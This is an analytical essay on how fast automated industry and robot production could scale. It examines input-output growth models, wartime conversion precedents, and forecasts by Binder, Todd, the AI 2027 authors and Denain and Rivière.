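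Ford, however, was still making vehicles, with workers and suppliers who had experience making them. A car plant that switched to missiles or shells would also have to learn to make a new product. This went badly at Mesquite even though the new product was only a slightly different shell. The estimate of 6 to 10 months is therefore probably a minimum for military conversion, except for products similar to cars, such as trucks.

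A new plant also takes time to reach full capacity. Rheinmetall's shell plant at Unterlüß in Germany opened in August 2025 after 15 months of construction, a record according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. Denain and Rivière consider two years normal in the West. Rheinmetall expects the plant to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and to reach its full capacity of 350,000 a year only in 2027. One of the fastest recent Western projects will therefore take at least two and a half years from the start of construction to full output.

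## Input-output models of how fast automated industry could double

Construction times limit how fast an automated industry could grow, but its doubling time also depends on how fast the plants that supply its steel, machines and electricity can double. In the three posts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables to calculate how fast an economy without human labour could grow. The first post estimates the fastest growth that present American production methods allow. The second estimates how long the economy would take to reach that rate, and the third estimates how much other production methods could raise it.

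### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Each entry in his tables gives the value of one industry's product that another industry uses to make a dollar's worth of its own output, such as the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used the tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize. The steel forecast was for an economy growing at an ordinary pace, so it supports the accounting method more than it supports any estimate of very fast growth.

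Everything an economy makes in a year becomes an input to other products, replaces worn-out capital, adds new capital, goes to households or leaves as exports. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Per dollar of output, A gives the inputs that production uses up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital an industry must own. Household consumption is c and exports are e.

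To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and looks for a mix of industries that all grow at the same rate g. Then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains of each product after inputs and wear, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Only one value of g goes with a mix in which every industry has a positive output. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann, who also imagined the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate it.

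A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One makes materials, such as steel and electricity, and the other makes equipment, including machines and buildings. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

| To make $1 a year of | Materials used up | Equipment owned |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Equipment | $0.40 | $0.50 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of equipment a year. That takes $40 of materials, and the materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it must make $50. The materials industry owns $2 of equipment per dollar of annual output and the equipment industry owns $0.50, so together they own $150 of equipment. Of the $100 of new equipment, $15 replaces what wears out and $85 adds to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 85/150 = 57% a year, which doubles it in 0.693/0.57 = 1.2 years. No other mix of the two industries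 grows faster if their outputs must grow in proportion.

Now suppose the same $150 of equipment is in the wrong places, with $140 in the materials industry and $10 in the equipment industry. The economy then makes $70 of materials and $20 of equipment. Households consume $48 of the materials. Of the new equipment, $15 replaces worn-out machines and only $5 adds to the stock, so growth is about 3 per cent a year. Both economies use the same methods and have the same amount of capital, but the second grows 17 times more slowly because it makes few machines and consumes most of what it produces.

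The von Neumann rate is related to the growth formula of the economists Harrod and Domar, which *Beyond capital fundamentalism* (Boianovsky, 2015) gives as the saving rate times the ratio of output to capital. Development planners in the 1950s used that formula to calculate how much capital a poor country needed. The von Neumann rate assumes a saving rate of 100 per cent, subtracts wear and uses the best mix of industries. In the first invented economy, it is 100/150 − 0.1 = 0.57.

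### The fastest growth with present methods

Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent set, which cover 398 industries. He first calculates growth as if labour cost nothing, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 share of a data centre, containing one eight-chip server, replaces about 130. The figure of 130 depends on Carlsmith's estimate that a thousand trillion calculations a second are enough to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

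The result also depends on how intensively the plants run. The table gives annual growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with doubling times in months. These apply to both output and productive capital, which grow at the same rate in this model.

| Utilization | Free labour | With robots and computers | Doubling time | Ten times the robot and computer cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
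| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 15 | 0.33 | 25 |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 12 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 7 | 0.69 | 12 |

The emergency level comes from a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers estimate how much they could make in an emergency if they could run at any hour. It corresponds to wartime operation around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Going from current to emergency utilization raises the growth rate by about 40 per cent, close to the gain in output that the median American aircraft plant got from longer hours in 1942. Those plants soon ran short of workers, but a robot workforce could sustain the longer hours. Binder expects an automated economy to run between the emergency level and continuous operation.

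If the economy grew at its maximum rate, construction would rise from its present 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Data centres would take only 0.5 per cent. Robot manufacturing would take only 1.4 per cent, which is why making robots ten times as expensive would not slow growth tenfold.

Binder then deducts for worse mineral deposits, delays and consumption, in that order. The next table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets.

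| Included in the model | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10) | 1.38 (6) |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 (11) | 1.26 (7) |
| Mining and fossil fuels needing twice the capital | 0.70 (12) | 1.20 (7) |
| Delays before new capital is useful | 0.59 (14) | 0.95 (9) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26) | 0.57 (15) |

Metals account for little of the deduction for mining. Falling copper and nickel ore grades would force miners to dig more rock, but Binder finds that worse metal deposits lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil matters much more, because building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust oil reserves. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to burn more coal and gas or switch to electricity. At projected 2030 costs and emergency utilization, an economy run entirely on nuclear power would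 grow at 0.50 a year, and one run on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at 0.45. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, even before any delays, so the headline rate of 0.59 is too high for an economy that gave up fossil fuels at those costs.

Delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy expands. If the economy grows at rate g per year and a factory takes L years to become useful, the delay in effect multiplies the materials the factory needs by e^(gL). At a growth rate of 0.59 and a delay of six months, the multiplier is 1.34. Faster growth raises the multiplier, which lowers the growth rate, so Binder repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

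Money spent on a building is tied up for an average of only about half the construction period, because builders buy the materials as they go. Binder's six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, which is about the usual time in China. Western factories usually take about two years, so their delay is about one year. Using that delay, with a little over a month for equipment, lowers growth modestly, from 0.66 to 0.59 before the deduction for mining. The first post does not separately include the time a new plant takes to reach full output, which can be more than a year.

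The last deduction depends on how much people want to consume now instead of later. Economists often calculate the best growth rate with Ramsey's formula, (g − ρ)/η, where ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. In an economy that could double every year, delaying consumption brings large gains, so even a fairly impatient planner would reinvest most output. Binder thinks competition between firms and countries would push investment higher still.

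He repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, and France one of the highest, 0.68. The average was 0.54, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable. So American production methods are not unusually suited to fast growth. He found no reliable figures for China, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

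### How long the economy would take to reach maximum growth

The present economy resembles the invented one with its machines in the wrong places. Binder's second post starts with a simple model of how it could get out of that position. Let Y be the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Investors put a share s of it each year into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. (In the earlier formula for weapons output, s was the weapons share.) The capital K of the automated sector then grows as

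dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from K = 0, the solution is

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector makes as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, this happens when K = vY. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

Americans invest about 13 per cent of national output in physical capital, including housing, so Binder takes 0.13 as a rough upper limit on s. With g = 0.56 and v = 3, a round figure for the existing economy, gv/s is 12.9 and t is ln 13.9 / 0.56, or 4.7 years. If s is 0.001, t is 13.3 years. Binder's answers of about five and twelve years are close to these, given the rounding.

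In this formula, halving investment, s, delays the first doubling by at most one doubling time at the rate g, here 1.2 years. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, a little over 1 per cent of American output, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. Those firms mostly build data centres, which cannot copy themselves. If the 2025 share of output went into an automated sector instead, the formula gives a first doubling after about 9 years, and twice the share brings it forward by a little more than a year.

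The formula has a flaw that makes it too pessimistic. A sector that reinvests all its output and grows at 0.56 a year must make at least 56 cents a year from each dollar of capital. Its v can therefore be no higher than 1/g, or 1.8, whereas the existing economy needs more capital because it includes a great deal of housing. With v = 1/g, the formula becomes

t = (1/g) ln(1 + 1/s)

and gives 3.9 years.

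Binder's fuller model has 71 industries, which makes the calculation manageable but lowers the growth rates slightly. A planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new capital. No industry can produce more than its capital allows, and household consumption stays at the present level. Binder measures progress mainly by the output of utilities (mostly electricity), because every industry needs energy. The table gives the years from the start to each doubling, assuming no construction delays.

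| Utilities output | Free labour, current utilization | Robots and computers, current utilization | Robots and computers, emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the present | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The corrected formula agrees fairly well with these results. For the two cases with robots and computers, the 71-industry growth rates are 0.53 and 0.71, which give 4.1 and 3.0 years for total output, compared with 4.3 and 2.4 years for utilities in the model. The formula overestimates the time at emergency utilization because it leaves out the extra output that existing plants produce as soon as they run longer. Since consumption does not rise, the planner can invest all of that extra output.

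In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months. The planner expands them first because they are small now compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Similarly, in the invented economy, if households keep consuming $48 of materials a year, equipment output doubles after 2.6 years and materials output after 5.7 years. Materials output doubles again in another 1.9 years, because by then the economy makes far more machines than it needs to replace.

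The first doubling of utilities takes longer when the model includes construction delays and saving. If investors save half of output and new capital takes half a year to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a saving rate of 30 per cent and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The model assumes mature automation from the first day, so any time spent learning to build the first automated factories would add to these figures. Binder notes that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten these times.

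### Why reusing existing capital helps so little

Reusing civilian capital did little to shorten the path to maximum growth in Binder's model, although conversion gave the United States its fastest growth in weapons output in 1942. Binder let the planner demolish any of the roughly $50 trillion of existing fixed assets and recover part of their value as new buildings and machines. Even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery, utilities doubled at most a few months sooner.

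This is partly because the model protects consumption. Most existing capital makes things that people use, so the planner cannot take it without lowering living standards. But much of the capital that a fast-growing economy does not need is housing, which is of little use for making machine tools even if its owners give it up. Binder also let households postpone buying durable goods such as cars, but this had a negligible effect because such goods make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

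Wartime governments protected consumption less. The United States halted car production, and Soviet consumption fell by half. These governments also put weapons ahead of new productive capital, whereas the planner in Binder's model expands nearly every kind of capital. In the model's fastest-growing economy, motor vehicles rise from 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of output, so the planner would keep the car plants and build more.

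Harsher wartime saving might help a little at the start, when protected consumption leaves the planner least to invest. It makes no difference later, because once the saving rate exceeds about 70 per cent, growth in the model depends on how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand.

### Changing the production methods

The first two posts assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and interest rates low. In the third post, Binder asks how fast an automated economy could grow if it chose its methods again, using only techniques that exist or once existed. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

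Part of the gain comes from removing what companies buy only because they employ people, such as offices, drivers' cabs, payroll systems and lunches. This change alone brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year with construction delays included, compared with 0.79 in the first post, which left them out. Binder is more confident in this step than in the others, which is reasonable because this step requires no guess about how production would respond to new prices.

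Binder also assumes that AI could bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones. Within a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes better management could close about a third of this gap, and attributes the rest to location, pricing and measurement error.

Shorter-lived machines could matter more. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a machine that lasts 30 years is worth building. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold in that time, so for nearly all its life the machine would add a negligible share of total output. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be the better choice. How much cheaper it could be is an engineering question, and Binder says he is unsure whether the largest saving he allows for is realistic.

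The last change is to use more labour per machine, since robots and computers in his model cost about 8 per cent of a human wage. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 a year, which is a doubling time of 6.5 months. With his most optimistic assumptions about cheap machines, the growth rate is 1.41 a year and the doubling time is 5.9 months.

Binder then looks for labour-intensive methods in old input-output tables. The von Neumann rate of the American economy, calculated with free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with many workers and few machines would suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern one. He allows his model to use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 industries whose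 products he can compare across the years. Using only the most directly comparable products and removing the costs of human staff, he gets a rate of 1.12 a year, which doubles output in about seven months. With all 97 industries and the other changes except the extra labour per machine, the rate is 1.69 to 1.84 a year, a doubling time of about five months.

The comparison gets weaker as he adds industries. A ton of aluminium is the same in 1947 and 2017, but he has to compare machinery by its inflation-adjusted dollar value. An economy that adopted 1947 methods would also need to make tools that nobody makes any more. He has not recalculated the effect of depletion for the new mix of methods.

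Construction delays limit the gain from better methods. If an economy could grow at rate a without delays, and all new capital takes L years to become useful, the actual rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a half-year delay, g is 0.70 when a = 1, 1.13 when a = 2, and 1.71 when a = 4. Each doubling of the productivity of capital raises growth by 50 to 60 per cent instead of 100. Binder gets his fastest results only by assuming that builders face no regulatory delays and work as fast as the quickest projects completed so far. With a doubling time of four months, the economy would double twice in the eight months Tesla needed for its Shanghai factory. This is possible because half-finished factories can make up a large share of a growing economy's capital, but it leaves little room for mistakes.

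### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 Forethought essay *The Industrial Explosion* estimates the doubling time in two simpler ways. The first compares the value of what factories make with the value of their capital. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. (The essay prints both figures in billions.) Automated factories could shorten this by running day and night, and skilled AI management might cut it by a further factor of two to four. But factories take time to build, and robots cost money. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the doubling time is roughly a year or less.

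Their second estimate starts from a robot that replaces a manual worker earning $40,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, it earns $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. This leaves out most of the cost of new factories, because the price of a robot today includes only a small yearly charge for a factory that the owner pays off over perhaps ten years. If robot numbers have to double in two years, the robots must pay for the factory in two years, which makes the factory's share of the price five times as high. A robot would also earn about five times its purchase price in two years, so a two-year doubling time looks affordable. Using cheap AI labour in place of human designers and managers might halve that to about a year.

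These figures agree with Binder's but are only partly independent of them. Davidson and Hadshar credit the first method to Binder and to Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's series. Both calculations also use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts. The second method is more independent, but Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. Their main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

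Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate afterwards. If robots and other machines become half as expensive to make, the same industrial base can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. From studies of other industries, they estimate that production would have to double between one and five times to halve the cost, and three times if it followed the record of the economy as a whole. With three, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling times are 1, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50 years, and however many follow, they add up to less than five years. Output cannot become infinite in five years, so the pattern must break down. Their upper bound on speed comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double in days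 or weeks.

The acceleration is less certain than the first doubling. A learning curve with a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling halves costs after about three doublings, which matches Davidson and Hadshar's middle value. But the wartime studies found such curves mostly in hours of labour, and at Calship the cost of a ship fell much less than the hours. An automated industry has hardly any human labour to save, so it would need to learn to use less capital. Binder found that new methods in the United States since 1947 used more capital per unit of output. Companies developed those methods because workers were expensive, so engineers with cheap labour and scarce machines might look for ways to save capital instead. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some type of machine or building may improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

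They also expect a large gain before robots take over, when AI systems direct human workers. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs to get roughly ten times present physical output. The tripling is hard to reconcile with Binder's figures, in which the best plants outperform the average by about half and management explains only a third of that gap. Even American aircraft plants in wartime gained only about 40 per cent, counted in aircraft.

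### Chips and full automation

All these calculations leave out shortages of particular products. Readers of Binder's first post suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because chip factories are very complex and take a long time to equip. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the capital an automated economy needs to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. He also said that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broader industry in his tables might contain a hidden bottleneck.

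That is a weakness of the method, because it treats every dollar of output in an industry as interchangeable. An economy with plenty of electronics factories may still lack the few machines that print the finest circuits. Until it has enough of them, chips would remain a vitamin part. The problem should be larger the more computing power AI needs relative to a human brain. In his reply, Binder concedes that AI needing a thousand times as much computing would slow growth considerably, though he doubts that this would last.

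Fast doubling also depends on machines doing nearly all the work. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. He reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places, which was often not the case in the American war economy of 1944. The machine economy needs only the industries that produce physical goods, so people could keep working as doctors, lawyers and babysitters without slowing it.

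The economists Trammell and Korinek support the basic claim with a different kind of growth model. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then reproduce themselves. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it. Binder's result is also conditional on full automation. He writes that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. According to an EA Forum post sharing a Forethought podcast interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

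## Forecasts of robot production based on the Second World War

Binder's models start with mature automation. Before that, people in ordinary factories would have to make the first few million robots, and several forecasters have used the Second World War to estimate how long this would take. Some base their estimates on the conversion of car plants to weapons production, and others on the growth rates of wartime output.

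### A billion robots a year from car factories

The best-known conversion estimate is in *How quickly could robots scale up*, published by the writer Benjamin Todd in January 2025. Todd assumes that robots become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, and first asks whether there would be demand for a billion a year. Humanoid robots then cost about $100,000 each, and makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. If the cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as it did for solar energy, a thousandfold increase in production lowers it to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that works round the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd expects the total to be less than $1 an hour after adding maintenance, electricity and computing, which he expects to become cheap eventually. That is a tenth or less of what a worker costs in a rich country.

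Todd estimates the potential supply of robots by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms, as much as 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that converted plants would be half as efficient, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. Because car companies switched to aircraft and tanks within a few years during the war, he thinks the switch to robots might take less than five years.

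Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year, with output doubling every 3.6 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, replied that combat aircraft production had risen roughly tenfold in the first one or two years and then doubled about once a year. He still thought a billion robots in five years was about right for an all-out human effort. Todd conceded that the wartime economy had not quite managed tenfold annual growth for five years.

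Growth at wartime rates would fall far short of a billion robots in five years. By Kokotajlo's own figures, output would rise 80- to 160-fold in that time, from 10,000 robots to about a million. American production of military aircraft rose 45-fold between 1939 and 1944, which would give 450,000 robots. Synthetic rubber production doubled every 5.5 months on average during the war, and even at that pace, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take more than seven years.

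Todd can answer that growth from 10,000 is the wrong measure. A converting car industry already has buildings, workers and suppliers, and the first multipliers would be large only because the starting number is small. His estimate therefore depends mainly on whether car plants could make half a ton of robots in place of each ton of cars.

Estimates based on floor space give far fewer robots than those based on weight. Denain and Rivière put car plants at about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. They estimate 0.09 humanoids per square foot from the plans for RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the robot maker Agility. At those rates, the floor space that now makes 90 million cars would make about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's number. The robot figure is doubtful, because it comes from a target of 10,000 robots a year that they cut by 40 per cent, and RoboFab now makes between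 150 and 500. Still, a small machine may need more factory capacity than its weight suggests. In wartime, a pound of fighter took more work to build than a pound of heavy bomber.

A reader of Todd's essay objected that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Car makers depend on several layers of suppliers, and a humanoid has many more finely fitted moving parts than a car. The reader compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers largely build by hand, and expected the scale-up to take 20 years. Kokotajlo was more optimistic, pointing out that Tesla already makes both cars and humanoids, that the two share batteries, motors and sensors, and that the first useful robots could be slow and clumsy and wear out within a year.

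If car plants could not be converted, Todd estimates that reaching a billion robots would take 17 years with output doubling every year, as Tesla's car production did for many years. It would take 44 years with output growing by 30 per cent a year, a pace many large companies have sustained. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make the process two to ten times faster than past scale-ups.

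### AI 2027 and the Willow Run argument

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional story about the arrival of superintelligence. In the story, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI systems plan new factories and officials waive the usual regulations. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, but it doubles faster because they can buy goods and equipment from the surrounding human economy.

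In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe how existing factories convert to making robots. The robots help to build better factories, and those factories make better robots, until the new economy is as large as the old one. They assume that the conversion goes about five times faster than in the Second World War because superintelligences manage it. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain.

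The million robots a month is roughly what American aircraft production would give if its growth were sped up fivefold. Aircraft output rose 45-fold in five years, so at five times the speed it would do so in one. Denain and Rivière assume, in one of their scenarios, that the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Multiplying that by 45 gives 9 million a year by the end of 2028, compared with 12 million in the story. The result depends heavily on the starting point, since the same growth from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would give only 700,000 a year.

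The doubling time of about a year rests partly on a calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant. The plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons. The appendix compares the plant's floor area with that of the Empire State Building and estimates that the plant itself weighs well under a million tons. It therefore produces more than its own weight each year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. But the plant receives steel, aluminium and many parts made elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply it, which would also have to double. Binder's estimates include these and also come to about a year, so they support the figure better.

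Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a separate argument from history in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He cites Ford's Willow Run plant, which was finishing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. He attributes the speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Superintelligences would have the talent, and he expects investors and governments to provide the rest. If officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, the argument goes, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is sceptical of this, but says he has only "vague heuristics" against it.

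Willow Run is a favourable example because it is the most famous success, and even there much went wrong. Better planning might have eased one of Ford's main difficulties, the armed forces' constant design changes.

Wartime investment offers a rough check on how much time better management could save. About two years separated the peak of government plant commitments from the peak of aircraft deliveries, and construction took only about nine months of that time. If superintelligent managers could eliminate all the time not spent on construction, the process would take 9 months instead of 24. This speed-up of nearly three times is close to Alexander's figure. The fivefold speed-up in the appendix would mean finishing the whole process in less than five months, so construction would also have to become much faster.

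These forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander refers readers to Todd for the robot numbers. The appendix to AI 2027 largely endorses the account of industrial growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which repeats Todd's billion-robot estimate. Denain and Rivière thank Kokotajlo for comments and his co-author Romeo Dean for ideas behind their own work on components.

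### Applying wartime acceleration to robots

Denain and Rivière use the record differently, and their method is the easiest to reproduce. They ask how much a sudden rise in demand raised output growth in six cases, then apply a similar increase to the growth of robot production. The first two columns of numbers in the table are theirs. The acceleration is the second multiplier divided by the first.

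| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time of output after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |
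| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |

Denain and Rivière take an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they call most comparable. Makers of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mainly for inspection and security, produced about 81,000 in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months, or growing by a factor of 2^(12/10) = 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, a doubling time of 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, a doubling time of 5 months. Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8 months.

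For mature products such as robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, the forecast doubling time is 10 to 16 months. Robotic arms were doubling only every 98 months, or growing by a factor of 1.09 a year, and the same calculation gives them a doubling time of 9.5 to 20 months. For wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuum cleaners, it gives 8 to 16 months. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the acceleration.

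Multiplying the annual multiplier by a fixed number has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to the continuous growth rate. If g is the growth rate before the shock and q the acceleration, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (g + ln q)

An acceleration of 1.4 adds 0.34 a year to the growth rate g, and one of 2.2 adds 0.79. A shock therefore shortens the doubling time of a slow-growing product much more than that of a fast-growing one. This assumes that the acceleration doesn't depend on how fast output was already growing, and six cases are too few to test that. American tanks and Western shells fit the assumption fairly well, since both accelerated by a factor of about 1.7 although tank output was already growing fast and shell output was flat.

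The result depends more on the choice of cases than on the arithmetic. Denain and Rivière's range leaves out synthetic rubber, which accelerated most, and FPV drones, which accelerated least. Including both would widen the estimated doubling time from 9.5–20 months to 5–32 months for robotic arms, and from 5–7 months to 3.5–8 months for quadrupeds.

There are reasons to leave out both synthetic rubber and FPV drones. Synthetic rubber output was negligible before the war, so its earlier multiplier means little, and the world drone total already included many drones made far from Ukraine. But making useful humanoids, like making synthetic rubber, would require mostly new plants and suppliers, and FPV drones are the only product on the list that is a kind of robot.

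The upper limit of 2.2 for the acceleration comes from American fighters alone. Over the four years from 1941 to 1944, fighter output grew by an average factor of 2.2 per year. Dividing that by the pre-war growth factor of 1.25 gives an acceleration of 1.7, so the top of the range may be too high for a surge that lasts several years.

Denain and Rivière then apply the method to humanoids. They assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months, that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and that a demand shock arrives then. Without the shock, output would grow 2.5-fold each year. An acceleration of 1.4 raises that multiplier to 3.5, so output grows 44-fold in three years, to 9 million robots a year. An acceleration of 2.2 raises it to 5.5, so output grows 170-fold, to 34 million. They round this to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Using the drone acceleration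 gives 5 million, and using the rubber one gives 320 million, more than three times the number of cars the world makes in a year.

The calculation holds the faster growth rate constant for three years, but wartime growth slowed as output rose. American aircraft output rose 14-fold by number and 28-fold by weight between 1940 and 1943, before leveling off in 1944. The same growth from 200,000 humanoids would give 3 to 6 million a year by the end of 2030.

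Denain and Rivière consider it unclear whether wartime cases give an optimistic or pessimistic forecast of robot production. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any wartime programme did. But markets cannot force car plants to stop making cars, as the American government did in February 1942.

### What the supply of parts allows

For this reason they made a second estimate by dividing the world's output of each major part by the number that one robot needs. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint that turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them.

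The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A humanoid uses 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no reducers went to other uses. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output fourfold by 2030 on their present plans and ten- to thirtyfold in response to a shock, because reducers need neither the clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chip-making. Todd's billion robots would need 2,000 times the present output of both types, so after a thirtyfold increase suppliers would have to expand another 67-fold.

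More dexterous robots would need more parts. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that drive its movements, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. Warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such dexterous hands.

The table compares Denain and Rivière's two estimates of annual output at the end of 2030, in millions, if the shock comes at the end of 2027. The wartime range for drones also covers wheeled robots. They consider the upper end still plausible for quadrupeds but hard to reach for humanoids and drones.

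| Robot | From wartime acceleration | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | above 15 |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

For humanoids and quadrupeds, the estimates based on parts are several times lower, partly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. Aircraft production from 1940 to 1943 gives almost the same range as these estimates, probably because aircraft makers also had to wait for plants and materials. Growth rates taken from the steepest part of the wartime curve leave out that delay.

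Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory floor space, equal to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the factories would take 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. The floor space estimate again depends on RoboFab reaching its production target. At its current rate of at most 500 robots a year, making ten million a year would need 1.4 billion square feet.

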